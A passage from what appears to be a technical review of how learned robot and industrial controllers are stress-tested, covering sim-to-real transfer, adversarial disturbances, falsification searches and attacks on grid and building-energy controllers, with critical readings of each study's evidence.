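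A year later, researchers at OpenAI turned to a five-fingered robot hand, which is much harder to control. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) had the hand turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one rotation or completed 50. Ten trials of the same policy gave 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 rotations. The median was 13, compared with 50 in simulation. Policies trained with fixed physical parameters had a median of 2, as did policies trained without delays, motor backlash and similar effects. Policies trained with no randomisation at all had a median of 0. The researchers interleaved these trials on the same hand so that any wear would affect all the policies alike.

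The hand often broke, and repairs changed it. The follow-up, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), reports that exactly the same block-turning policy averaged 4.0 rotations when it was run again, down from 18.8, presumably because the physical setup had changed. This drop is larger than many of the differences between training methods reported in robot papers, most of which never repeat a test a year later.

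The researchers let a program widen each parameter's range whenever the policy performed well on the current one. With equal training time, this method averaged 13.3 rotations, compared with 2.7 for ranges chosen by hand. A version trained for months averaged 32.0. The researchers used the same method to train a policy for a Rubik's cube, with sensors inside the cube measuring how far each face had turned. In ten attempts at a sequence of 43 turns and flips, the hand completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. It never completed the sequence when cameras replaced the sensors.

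The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked it with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns under each condition, but they did not count successes. In simulation, they measured the effect of a related fault, in which a random joint stopped working partway through a run. Failures rose sharply and then declined as the network's memory adjusted, but performance never quite reached that of runs in which the joint had been broken from the start.

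Turning objects in a robot hand is still difficult. *DexMani* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 57.5 per cent on the LEAP hand, higher than those of the methods it was compared with.

### Quadrupeds outdoors

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, tested a four-legged robot called ANYmal outside the laboratory. They trained a "teacher" policy in simulation that could observe the terrain, the friction and the forces on the feet. They then trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using only a short history of joint and body-motion readings, which the real robot also has. Although the simulated ground was always rigid, the real robots walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water.

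The indoor tests were more controlled, with ten trials at each step height. The robot carried a 10-kilogram load, more than a fifth of its own weight, which the researchers had never simulated. It still climbed steps up to 13.4 centimetres high, but with an older controller based on a model of the robot, it could not climb any. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the learned controller drove two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) reports that ANYmal, with a later controller that also used terrain sensors, completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, stopping only for a detached shoe and new batteries.

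Long runs like these are good evidence about common conditions but weaker evidence about rare ones. Assuming the competition involved four hours of walking, a controller that failed three times in four hours on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing it with no failures. Nobody measured the friction or the forces along the way, so it is hard to say which disturbances the robots survived.

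The comparison with the older controller also does not show which part of the training helped, because the two controllers differed in almost every way. Lee and colleagues tested the effects of memory, the teacher and the gradually harder terrain one at a time, but in simulation.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Lee and colleagues trained a single student policy to reproduce both the teacher's actions and the teacher's internal summary of the terrain. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used a separate network to infer the conditions. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, is trained in two stages, both in simulation.

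In the first stage, the program supplies 17 numbers that describe the robot's situation: the mass and position of its load, the strength of each of its 12 motors, and the ground's friction and local height. An encoder network compresses these to 8 numbers, which the walking policy receives along with the robot's state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.

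The 17 numbers are unavailable on a real robot, so in the second stage an *adaptation module* learns to predict the 8 compressed numbers from the last half second of states and actions. For instance, if a leg moves less than commanded, the robot may be carrying something heavy. The correct values are available in simulation, so this stage needs only supervised learning. The simulated robot walks using the module's estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy issues a hundred commands a second.

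The module does not have to work out what is physically wrong. The warehouse robot, for example, has to brake earlier whether its mass has doubled or its braking force has halved. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues compared their method with one that estimates the physical values themselves, and with a single policy trained to tolerate the whole range:

| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
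| One tolerant policy | 62.4% |
| Estimate the physical values | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Policy given the true compressed numbers | 76.2% |

Conditions in this test changed about once a second on average, so the module had to keep up.

The hardware tests used a 12-kilogram quadruped. Each indoor condition had five trials, or two if a method failed so badly that more would endanger the robot. Training had included loads of up to 6 kilograms, but the robot carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed an oily patch in 90 per cent of runs. In one recorded run, the module's estimate shifted as the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the floor was slippery. The robot got down the steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, though it had never encountered stairs in training.

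With the module switched off, the robot mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but failed to move forward. The walking policy had learned to rely on the module's estimate, so removing the estimate handicaps the policy, and the result does not prove that adapting works better than tolerating. The fair comparison is with the tolerant policy, which Kumar and colleagues left out of the hardware tests to protect the robot.

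Other hardware experiments come closer to a fair test. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the one without in 8 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance. On OpenAI's robot hand, the median was 13 rotations with memory and 3.5 without, but the researchers ran those trials at different times. *ADAPT* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison of two humanoid policies with the same architecture and training, only one of which received an estimate of the outside forces on the robot's joints. The researchers pushed the real robot's torso and shoulder and hung weights of 1 to 4 kilograms from one hand. The estimate helped the robot compensate for these forces while following commands.

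On balance, adaptation seems to help with lasting changes, but the policy itself has to tolerate brief ones such as shoves. Kumar and colleagues still trained their walking policy on widely varied conditions, and they report that sudden drops on stairs sometimes made the robot fall.

### Searching for the sequence that makes a robot fall

The ANYmal that hiked up a mountain was about as robust as any walking robot in 2022. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy, the attacker, to search for a series of small, realistic disturbances that could still topple the robot.

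The attacker could change the operator's speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, or 0.5 radians per second for turning. It could also falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and, in simulation, apply forces of up to 15 newtons along each axis at the feet. Only the forces are physical perturbations, because the orientation error is a false observation and the altered commands change what the robot is told to do. Each disturbance took at least 0.2 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum. The 3-degree limit came from measurements on a flat indoor floor, where the robot's estimation errors reached almost 3 degrees.

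At each step, the attacker observed the robot's state and chose the next disturbance. It lost a point for every step on which the robot stayed up and gained smaller rewards for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. An attacker given the robot's own reward with the sign reversed learned to make the robot walk badly instead of making it fall, because a fall would have ended the robot's penalties. Attackers also tended to flip between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do, so Shi and colleagues penalised large network weights to smooth the output.

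The learned attacker was first tested on a simple walking controller without terrain sensors, using pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests, including constant pushes, random pushes every two seconds and brief impacts, produced no falls in 1,000 simulated trials. The learned attacker made the robot fall every time. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also had five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of its speed commands. Three succeeded, and their robots lasted 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker restricted to a similar view and five changes a second needed 1.38 seconds to topple the robot.

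The results of the random tests and the search are compatible. No falls in 1,000 trials suggests that pushes of those kinds topple the robot less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. A fall may require a particular series of pushes, each timed to the robot's posture. If a fall required the right choice between two directions at each of 20 successive moments, random pushes would cause one about once in a million attempts. The comparison favours the attacker, however, because it could respond to the robot at every control step and the random tests could not. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but learned attacks within that limit still made the robot fall.

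In simulation, no single attack channel was enough to make the robot fall under the hiking controller within the limits, but any two together were. On stairs, an attacker that could observe the terrain turned the robot toward an edge and then made it fall.

Shi and colleagues then tested the attack on the real robot on flat ground. They could not reproduce the forces precisely, so they used only commands and false orientations. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and the researchers stopped it before it hit the floor. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed upright. Both results matched the simulation. The test is good evidence that the weakness is real, but weaker evidence about physical perturbations, because nothing physical changed. The researchers do not say how many times they ran it.

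The hike gives a rough idea of how often the robot falls on that mountain, while a search like this tests whether any sequence within the limits can make it fall. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such a failure in use "non-negligible". The errors in their attack are realistic in size, but each was chosen to suit the robot's posture and to fit with a matching command. It is unknown how often such a combination occurs by accident.

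### What retraining gained

Shi and colleagues next trained the hiking controller further in simulation against an attacker that used all three channels. The robot faced this attacker with 5 per cent probability and the usual random disturbances otherwise. They kept this probability low because an attacker that often succeeds can teach a robot to be too cautious.

New attackers then failed to topple the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On the real robot, it withstood the attack while an operator also pushed it. The added robustness had little effect on performance, with average speed error changing by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four types of simulated terrain.

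The best sign that the gain extends to physical changes comes from tests on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the retrained controller kept its balance and the original soon lost it. But the paper illustrates this with sequences of photographs and does not report the number of runs. Lee and colleagues' older controller had also walked on a wet whiteboard, but the two tests cannot be compared without measurements of friction and pushing force.

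A controller may still have weaknesses even if a second attack fails. After Shi and colleagues retrained the simple controller against pushes toward one side, a new attacker made it fall by pushing toward the other. The same method also toppled a simulated quadruped under model predictive control, so these weaknesses are not limited to neural networks.

*Keep on Going* (2025) applies a related idea to humanoids. Its attacker disturbs observations and actions but has a limited number of attacks, so it learns to save them for when the robot is most vulnerable. The humanoid then trains against this attacker.

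### Recent trials with pushes, loads and faults

Training now covers many of the faults that early simulators left out. The humanoid in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) trained with joint sensor errors of up to 2 degrees, varying battery sag, and sudden changes in horizontal speed of up to 0.5 metres per second. Tests on real machines are harder to compare, partly because few researchers measure the disturbance.

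In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers kicked and pushed a humanoid as it walked or ran. The robot kept or resumed its commanded motion in all 20 evaluated trials, including four in which it fell and got up again. The researchers excluded one more trial, in which a kick triggered the hardware's protective shutdown. If the falls and the shutdown count as failures, the robot succeeded in 16 of 21 trials. The researchers did not control the force of the kicks and say that the trials do not establish how strong a kick the robot can withstand.

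*Booster Lab* (2026) reports that a humanoid stayed up when struck by a 10-kilogram ball released from a height of 1.3 metres, and estimates the impulse at up to about 50 newton-seconds. A ball falling that far has a momentum of about 50 newton-seconds, so the estimate assumes that it transfers nearly all of its momentum to the robot, whereas a glancing blow would transfer less.

In *FORGE* (2026), a humanoid succeeded in all 20 trials with no load, all 20 with half a kilogram, and 18 of 20 with 1 and 2 kilograms. The policy had learned from demonstrations with each of these loads, so the trials did not test unfamiliar ones. The paper also includes recordings of representative runs with a 30-newton push on the wrist and a pull on the body.

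*RPL* (2026) has the strictest rule, under which a single misstep ended the trial. A humanoid had to cross a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in both directions. It completed three of five trials both without a load and with a 2-kilogram load. One of the failures with the load happened because the load swung. Five trials per condition are too few to show whether the load made a difference, since three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

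*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a quadruped controller for broken motors that resembles Rapid Motor Adaptation. One network infers from recent motion which motors have failed, and its output activates policies trained for that fault. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), research on such faults has mostly covered only walking and a fixed list of faults. A quadruped that carries an arm also has to tilt its body to reach things, and a weak leg can prevent that even if the robot can still walk.

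Simulation results can also favor the wrong policy. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two quadruped policies, one of which had learned to save energy. The other policy handled harder terrain in simulation, but it failed all five runs on a real course with two platforms and a ramp, while the energy-saving policy completed four of five. Each policy had only five runs, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. Since the policies differed mainly in the energy penalty, this is one of the few hardware tests that suggest which training choice made a policy more robust.

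### Staying within a safety limit

Most of these trials ask whether the robot completed its task. SPiDR, the method that kept a simulated arm within its joint limits in most of RobustRLlib's drawer tests, comes from a study that also measured safety on two real machines. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from domain randomization with a limit on the expected safety cost. A policy can respect this limit on average in simulation and still exceed it in reality, where the dynamics may be worse than average. They therefore train with a higher cost,

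c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λv(s, a),

where c is the ordinary safety cost. To calculate v, the program simulates the same action under several sets of physical parameters and adds up the variances of the predicted next states. If every simulated car takes a gentle bend in the same way, the penalty is small. If some skid on a fast bend and others do not, it is large, and the policy learns to slow down. The weight λ sets how much this disagreement counts. As and colleagues prove that the real cost stays within its limit if the penalty is at least as large as the possible harm from the simulator's errors. Engineers cannot check that condition without data from the real machine.

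The tests used a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, with ten. For the quadruped, every step on which a joint entered the outer quarter of its range counted toward the cost. Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limit, and on the car they also performed better, because the other policies drove too fast and overshot the target. Widening the range of parameters is not always enough. In a simulated version of the car task, domain randomization still broke the limit when the throttle's range was four times as wide.

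With RAMU, another method from the drawer tests, the quadruped followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. It never fell with SPiDR. But only SPiDR trained on varied physics, so the result mostly repeats Peng and colleagues' finding about variation. In their paper, As and colleagues themselves say that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

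The researchers published 75 videos of the quadruped, five for each policy, which leaves less room for choosing flattering ones than a single highlight reel would. The choice of λ is a greater concern, because they tuned the method on the same machines they used to test it. They began with a large λ and lowered it on the real machine until the measured cost came close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the first run is safe, and the later runs only recover performance. A stricter test would fix λ on one robot and then measure the cost on another, or on the same robot after a repair.

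## Simulated tests of industrial and infrastructure controllers

Researchers test faults such as the loss of four generators in simulation, because nobody will shut down generators on a working grid to see how a new controller responds. A plant typically fails by crossing a limit on temperature, pressure or voltage, often some time after the fault or bad decision that caused the problem. This is usually less visible than a robot falling.

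For illustration, suppose a server room must stay within 2 degrees of 20 °C. The servers warm it by 0.2 degrees per minute, and the cooling removes 0.3 degrees per minute at full power. If the servers start from idle and the cooling takes 5 minutes to have an effect, the room reaches 21 degrees before it begins to cool. If fouled pipes lengthen this delay to 12 minutes, the room reaches 22.4 degrees, even if the controller reacts at once. A controller that keeps increasing the cooling command during the delay will then make the room too cold.

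An actuator that has reached its maximum is *saturated*. If half the cooling units fail, full power removes only 0.15 degrees per minute, so the room warms by 0.05 degrees per minute and passes 22 degrees after 40 minutes. Once the units have failed, no policy can do better. A policy that had cooled the room to 19 degrees beforehand would have given the repair crew an hour. But a controller trained only on normal operation gets no reward for this extra cooling, and a fault that occurs once in ten years may never appear in its training data.

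Faults can also spread through coupled equipment. In a power grid, when a protective device disconnects an overloaded line, the power flows through the remaining lines and may overload them too (Broda-Milian, 2024, *The ART of CityLearn*).

Many tests of plant controllers check the limits directly, because total reward is a poor measure of brief violations. A few minutes at 22.7 degrees may ruin the servers but hardly change the total reward for a year.

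### Searching for a negative safety margin

A *signed safety margin* measures how far a run stayed from breaking a requirement. For the server room it is

margin = min over t of ( 2 − |T(t) − 20| ),

where T(t) is the temperature at time t. If the room's largest deviation is a peak of 21.5 degrees, the margin is 0.5. If it peaks at 22.7 degrees, the margin is −0.7, and the minus sign means that the controller broke the requirement.

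Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that involve time, extends this idea. A condition that must always hold is scored by its margin at the worst moment, and one that must hold at some point within ten minutes is scored by its margin at the best moment in that period. If two conditions must both hold, the smaller margin counts. The two margins may be in different units, such as degrees and metres of water, so the choice of scale affects which condition a search concentrates on.

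*Falsification* is a search for conditions that make the margin negative. The program simulates the plant under several patterns of disturbance, computes the margin for each, and uses the results to choose new patterns. For example, if three patterns of server load give margins of 1.1, 0.5 and 0.8, it might next try variations on the second. The search stops if it finds a negative margin, which proves that the controller can fail in the simulated plant. It also stops when it runs out of simulations, but that doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

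### Learned and classical controllers on nine systems

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) applied falsification to nine simulated systems from seven domains, including driving, chemical processing and power generation. Each system came with a classical controller. Five of these controllers used model predictive control, and the others relied mainly on PID control or its simpler form, PI. Both PID and PI set the command from the current and accumulated error, and PID also uses the error's rate of change. Song and colleagues trained controllers for the same systems with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, including DDPG, A2C, PPO, SAC and TD3.

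The researchers first ran each controller on 100 random input signals, such as the acceleration of the car ahead or the flow of steam into a condenser. They scored the controllers on five kinds of requirement: hard limits, the size of deviations from a target, time spent in a steady state, recovery after a disturbance, and performing the intended task. The last requirement identifies controllers that stay safe by doing nothing, such as a cruise control that never moves the car.

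In seven systems, the classical controllers did at least as well as the learned ones on the hard limits. They did worse on the steam condenser and the water tank, where PID control made the output oscillate and briefly overshoot. The learned controllers had the most trouble with automatic parking and the wind turbine. Song and colleagues attribute this to tasks having several control outputs or requirements, because a reward that covers only some requirements can lead a policy to neglect the rest.

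They then searched for violations of the hard limits with four search methods. Each method had 30 trials per controller and up to 300 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of trials in which the most successful method broke the limit, for eight of the nine systems:

| System | Classical controller | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 16 | DDPG 1, SAC 9, TD3 25 |
| Lane keeping | 30 | DDPG 0; PPO, A2C and SAC 30 each |
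| Parking | 0 | DDPG and TD3 30 each |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | DDPG, PPO and TD3 0 each |
| Engine fuel control | 11 | DDPG 0; PPO and A2C 30 each |
| Wind turbine | 30 | DDPG and PPO 0 each |
| Steam condenser | 30 | DDPG, PPO and A2C 0 each |
| Water tank | 30 | DDPG and TD3 0 each |

On the ninth system, a rocket landing, the learned controller failed in the first simulation of every trial. The searches that found a failure in the classical controller needed about 80 simulations on average.

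At least one learned controller did better than the classical one on seven of the eight systems in the table. This comparison favors the learned controllers because it compares the best of two to four, picked after the test, with the single classical controller supplied with the model. An engineer would have to choose without knowing the results, and the PPO controllers for lane keeping and fuel control failed every time.

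The condenser's PID controller and both learned parking controllers broke their limits in the first simulation of every trial, so finding those failures needed no clever search. The wind turbine is a better case for searching, because its classical controller did better in the random tests but was the only one for which the searches found failures.

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. The fuel-control results partly support this. One method found failures in the PPO controller in all 30 trials while two others never did, so a score of zero from a single method is weak evidence of safety. But all four methods scored zero on the learned reactor controllers, which could mean either that those controllers are safe or that the methods missed their failures.

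### The smallest change that breaks a requirement

Song and colleagues varied the inputs to each plant but left its physical parameters at their documented values, so they did not test cases such as a pump that delivers less water than the model assumes. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a controller's *tolerance* as the largest set of parameter deviations under which every possible run still meets the requirement. Tolerance analysis is used to find this set for a finished policy, whereas in a robust MDP the set of dynamics is given and the policy has to be found.

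Computing the whole set is intractable for a neural network in a complex plant, so the researchers look for the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement. They divide each parameter's change by the width of its tested range and combine the results into one distance from nominal. A violation at a distance of 0.3 proves that the controller doesn't tolerate every deviation of that size, but smaller deviations may also cause violations.

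The method uses two nested searches. The outer search selects a deviation, such as 10 per cent less inflow. The inner search varies the plant's starting state or inputs to find the lowest margin under that deviation. The outer search then uses this margin to select the next deviation.

In an earlier study, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared two ways of running the outer search. One picked deviations at random. The other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search like the one in IWOCS, to guide its choices. Each had three runs of 100 deviations per controller. These are the combined results for the industrial and driving systems, some of whose learned controllers came from Song and colleagues:

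| Controller | Violations, random | Violations, guided | Smallest distance, random | Smallest distance, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank, PID | 108 | 61 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Water tank, TD3 | 90 | 45 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Cruise control, classical | 1 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 55 | 43 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Fuel control, PID or DDPG | 0 | 0 | none | none |

In every case where there were violations to find, guided search found smaller deviations that caused them than random search did. It usually found fewer violations because it concentrated on the border between safe and unsafe conditions, where many of its attempts were safe. Random search is better for estimating how much of the tested range is unsafe. On the water tank, random search found violations at 36 per cent of the deviations with PID and 30 per cent with the learned controller.

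By this test, neither classical nor learned controllers are generally more tolerant. In the water tank, the PID controller failed at a fifth of the distance at which the learned one failed, but in cruise control the classical controller tolerated far more. Zhang and colleagues report that classical controllers had larger safe regions on several systems, including cruise control and a pole on a cart, but they did not set out to compare the two types.

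As conditions worsened, the margins of classical controllers often declined smoothly, while those of learned controllers tended to drop suddenly. The learned water-tank controller's margin went from positive to negative over a small change in the inflow rate. If this pattern holds more widely, a learned controller's good margin under one set of conditions is weak evidence that it will cope with slightly worse ones. The PID controller for the cart and pole was an exception among the classical controllers, with a margin that stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. This made guided search less effective, because a flat margin doesn't show which changes in conditions bring the controller closer to failure.

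The fuel-control test covered only errors in two engine sensors, which alter the controller's observations but not the engine's dynamics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both controllers are always robust within the range Toyota specified. But their inner search used CMA-ES, which never broke the classical fuel controller in Song and colleagues' tests, although another method broke it in 11 of 30 trials. The two studies may have used different limits or inputs, but repeating the tolerance test with the more successful method would show whether the controllers are robust or the search was weak.

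The 2024 study compared the nested search with a single search that minimises the sum of the distance and the margin. The single search can select a larger deviation when the engineer wants to find the smallest one that breaks the limit. For example, a deviation of 0.1 with a margin of −0.01 barely breaks the limit and scores 0.09, while a deviation of 0.5 with a margin of −0.6 scores −0.1 and would be selected instead.

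With 10,000 simulations each, the nested search found smaller violations than the single search on all five systems where both could run. On the water tank, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.296 for the nested search and 0.299 for the single search, and the single search found 300 violations to the nested search's 54. Zhang and colleagues then added a hint that steers the nested search toward deviations that make the plant's worst run differ from its worst run under nominal conditions. With the hint, the nested search found smaller violations on four of six systems but larger ones on cruise control and the water tank.

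### Power grids: losing several generators

Grid operators commonly plan for the loss of any one component. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for cases where up to four generators are forced down at once. They used two standard test networks with 30 and 57 buses, which are the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. The controller operates batteries at five buses in the smaller network and four in the larger one.

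For each hour of a simulated day, the program first calculates the cheapest way to meet demand. A simulated attacker then reduces the output of chosen generators to raise costs, disturb voltages and overload lines as much as possible. The policy then observes the voltages, the power flowing into the network and the batteries' charge levels, and sets each battery's output. It receives accurate readings of the damaged network, so the attack is a physical perturbation.

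The training method is a form of *constrained reinforcement learning*, which maximises the return subject to limits, here on voltages, line loads and batteries. Each limit has a penalty weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit. Early in training, a second program also replaces any command that breaks a limit with the nearest one that does not. The policy gradually takes over according to

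a = β × (policy's command) + (1 − β) × (corrected command),

where β rises from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 training steps.

The formula doesn't guarantee that training stays within the limits throughout, although Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues say that it does. If a battery may deliver at most 50 megawatts and the policy asks for 70, the corrected command is 50, and at β = 0.5 the battery receives a command for 60. Any mixture of the two breaks the limit, because the corrected command is already the permissible one closest to the request. The excess is harmless in a simulator but would matter if the policy trained on a live grid.

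The trained policy stayed within all limits in every test scenario. Its average cost was within 5.2 per cent of the cost found by an optimal power-flow calculation on the 30-bus network and within 2.04 per cent on the 57-bus network. The paper gives the number of test scenarios as 5,000 in one place and 500 in another. With no failures in 500 independent scenarios, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6 per cent, or about 0.06 per cent with 5,000.

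Speed is the main argument for using a learned policy here. The policy needed 0.21 milliseconds per decision. The paper puts the computing burden at 817 times that for a conventional optimiser and 14,805 times for model predictive control. If these factors are ratios of running time, the optimiser took about 0.17 seconds and model predictive control about 3 seconds. The optimiser would then also have met the researchers' sub-second deadline for emergencies, at least on a network of this size. The gap would probably be wider in absolute terms on larger networks, but the study did not test any.

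The size and location of the batteries make the task easier. Each battery holds 1,000 megawatt-hours and has a maximum output of between 30 and 80 megawatts. Each starts 90 per cent full, so it could run at full power for 11 to 30 hours. The attacker can target only generators that have a battery at the same bus, so the replacement power enters the network where the lost power did. A grid with small batteries away from the targeted generators would be a harder test.

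In the paper's detailed example, the attack lowered the voltage at the worst of three selected buses from 1.01 to 0.97 times its nominal value, and the batteries restored it to 1.01. The voltages at these buses stayed within the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05 even during the attack, so the line loads are better evidence that the batteries fixed a real problem. One line that normally carried at most about 35 megawatts reached 252 during the attack, and the batteries brought its load back to an acceptable level.

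The study did not include a learned baseline trained without attacks, so its results show that a learned policy can handle these losses, but not how much of that ability comes from training against the worst case.

### Building energy: falsified readings

An intruder can also falsify what the controller observes without tampering with the equipment, as in the SA-MDP. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah studied this in CityLearn, a simulator of building energy use (*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Learned controllers charged and discharged one home's battery to reduce its demand on the grid. The controllers observed 31 quantities, including the weather, electricity prices, solar output and the battery's charge. The simulator took or calculated these from recorded data.

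The simplest attack was designed to make the controller choose any action other than its usual one. It succeeded for nearly every observation but had only a small effect on electricity use, because neighbouring actions charge the battery by similar amounts. An attack that steered the controller toward the most wasteful action more than tripled consumption, but its changes to the readings were large enough to be obvious. A third attack, new in this study, was designed only to reverse the choice between charging and discharging. It distorted the readings about as little as the simplest attack did but had more than twice the effect.

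The share of decisions that an attack changes is a poor measure of harm. In a plant, harm depends more on the size and direction of each change and on how much time there is to correct it.

With the same learning algorithm, a controller that chose from a fixed list of charging levels suffered about a quarter as much harm as one that could choose any level. A likely reason is that a small change in the readings always shifts a continuous command slightly, but changes a choice from a list only if it makes another option rank higher.

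The researchers also tested whether the attacks could be detected. When they restricted the distortions enough, a statistical test could not distinguish the altered readings as a group from ordinary ones, but jumps between successive readings still revealed the attack. The attacks that passed the statistical test had an insignificant effect on the controller that chose from a fixed list of commands but still harmed the one with continuous commands.

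As a defence, Broda-Milian and colleagues used ATLA, which trains a controller against a learned attacker. This controller lost the least performance under every attack. But it saved less energy than the ordinary controller when there was no attack, and it still used more electricity under the simplest attack. When the attacker in training was allowed larger distortions, the controller learned never to use the battery, so false readings could not worsen its performance, but it also saved no energy.

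According to Broda-Milian's longer account, ATLA training made the controller rely more on the time of day, which the attacker could not alter, and much less on the battery's charge level and the home's current demand. Those two readings would also reveal a physical change, such as a battery that no longer holds its charge or a new appliance. A defence against false readings could therefore make the controller slower to detect real faults, though the experiments did not test this.

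They also did not simulate the surrounding grid. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite simulations of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5 per cent of the total load could, with the right timing, cause cascading failures. One home's battery is far too small for that, so the single-building results show how wasteful the controller can become but cannot show whether an attack could cause a blackout.

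### Combining classical and learned control

Classical and learned controllers often failed on different systems, so it is natural to combine them. On four of their systems, Song and colleagues tried averaging the two controllers' commands, switching between the controllers at random, and switching according to the situation. For example, the last method could use the faster-recovering controller when the error is large and the more accurate one otherwise.

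They recommend the hybrid that switches by situation, which scored best in most of their performance comparisons. In their falsification tests, however, the most successful search broke this hybrid in 11 of 30 trials on both cruise control and the chemical reactor, while it broke the averaging hybrid in only 4 trials on cruise control and 1 on the reactor. No search broke either hybrid on fuel control or the water tank. A plant owner who cares mainly about the hard limit might therefore prefer averaging, even if it follows the target less closely.

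How well random switching worked depended heavily on how often the program chose a controller. With a choice every second, at least one search broke the hybrid in all 30 trials on the reactor and on fuel control, but no search broke it on either system with a choice every tenth of a second. Fast switching probably works much like averaging because the plant responds too slowly to follow each command. A second under the wrong controller can be enough to cause trouble.

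A hybrid can also divide the work so that the learned part never operates the plant. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to find good values for two of three controls, then a retuned PI controller to run the third. The researchers work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing.

*A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation based on experience with machines such as gas and wind turbines. Its three controls, velocity, gain and shift, have hard limits at 0 and 100. The operating cost of a step affects the readings only five to nine steps later, so when a controller changes the gain, the effect on the cost readings is delayed and spread over several steps. Measurement noise grows with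 the cost, and part of the state is hidden.

Gu and colleagues asked each controller to bring the output from 50 to 70 and keep it there at low cost. They trained 50 controllers with each of three algorithms. Those trained with TD3 and DDPG either succeeded or failed badly, with little in between. One failed TD3 controller drove the output to 100. The rewards are negative, so higher is better:

| Controller | Total reward |
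|---|---|
| PI control, gain and shift commands at neutral | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 controller | −204.92 |
| Hybrid | −203.46 |

The hybrid matched the best learned controller without the risk of getting a failed one. Engineers still have to identify a successful training run to copy its settings, but they can do that in simulation before the plant starts.

The experiment doesn't show that finding the settings required reinforcement learning. The best TD3 controller held the gain command at its minimum and the shift command at its maximum. In Hein and colleagues' version of the benchmark, each command changes a control by a fixed amount per time step, so these constant commands push the gain to its lower limit of 0 within 10 time steps and the shift to its upper limit of 100 within 18, and both stay there. Trying the four combinations of extreme commands with a PI controller would have found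 the same settings, but Gu and colleagues compared the hybrid only with a PI controller whose other two commands stayed at neutral.

By Hein and colleagues' formulas, lowering the gain from 50 to 0 cuts the operating cost by about 71 per cent, before delay and noise are included. At a velocity of 70, it also raises the basic measure of fatigue, or wear, from about 42 to 67. Gu and colleagues' reward gives operating cost and fatigue very little weight compared with output error, so a plant with expensive parts might need different settings.

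Gu and colleagues call the hybrid robust because it works the same way every time, whereas training a neural network can go wrong by chance. They did not test it with changed plant dynamics, delayed commands or a disabled actuator. Hein and colleagues designed the original benchmark so that the best policy keeps adjusting its controls, and fixed settings may do badly when demand changes or a part wears. The hybrid's PI controller can correct the velocity, but the gain and shift stay fixed.

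### What a simulated plant leaves out

Hein and colleagues meant their benchmark to be difficult in the same ways as a real plant, so that researchers could compare methods without company data. They say it does not approximate any real system. Success on it suggests that a method can cope with delay and hidden state in general, but is little help in predicting how much fouling a particular heat exchanger can take before its controller fails.

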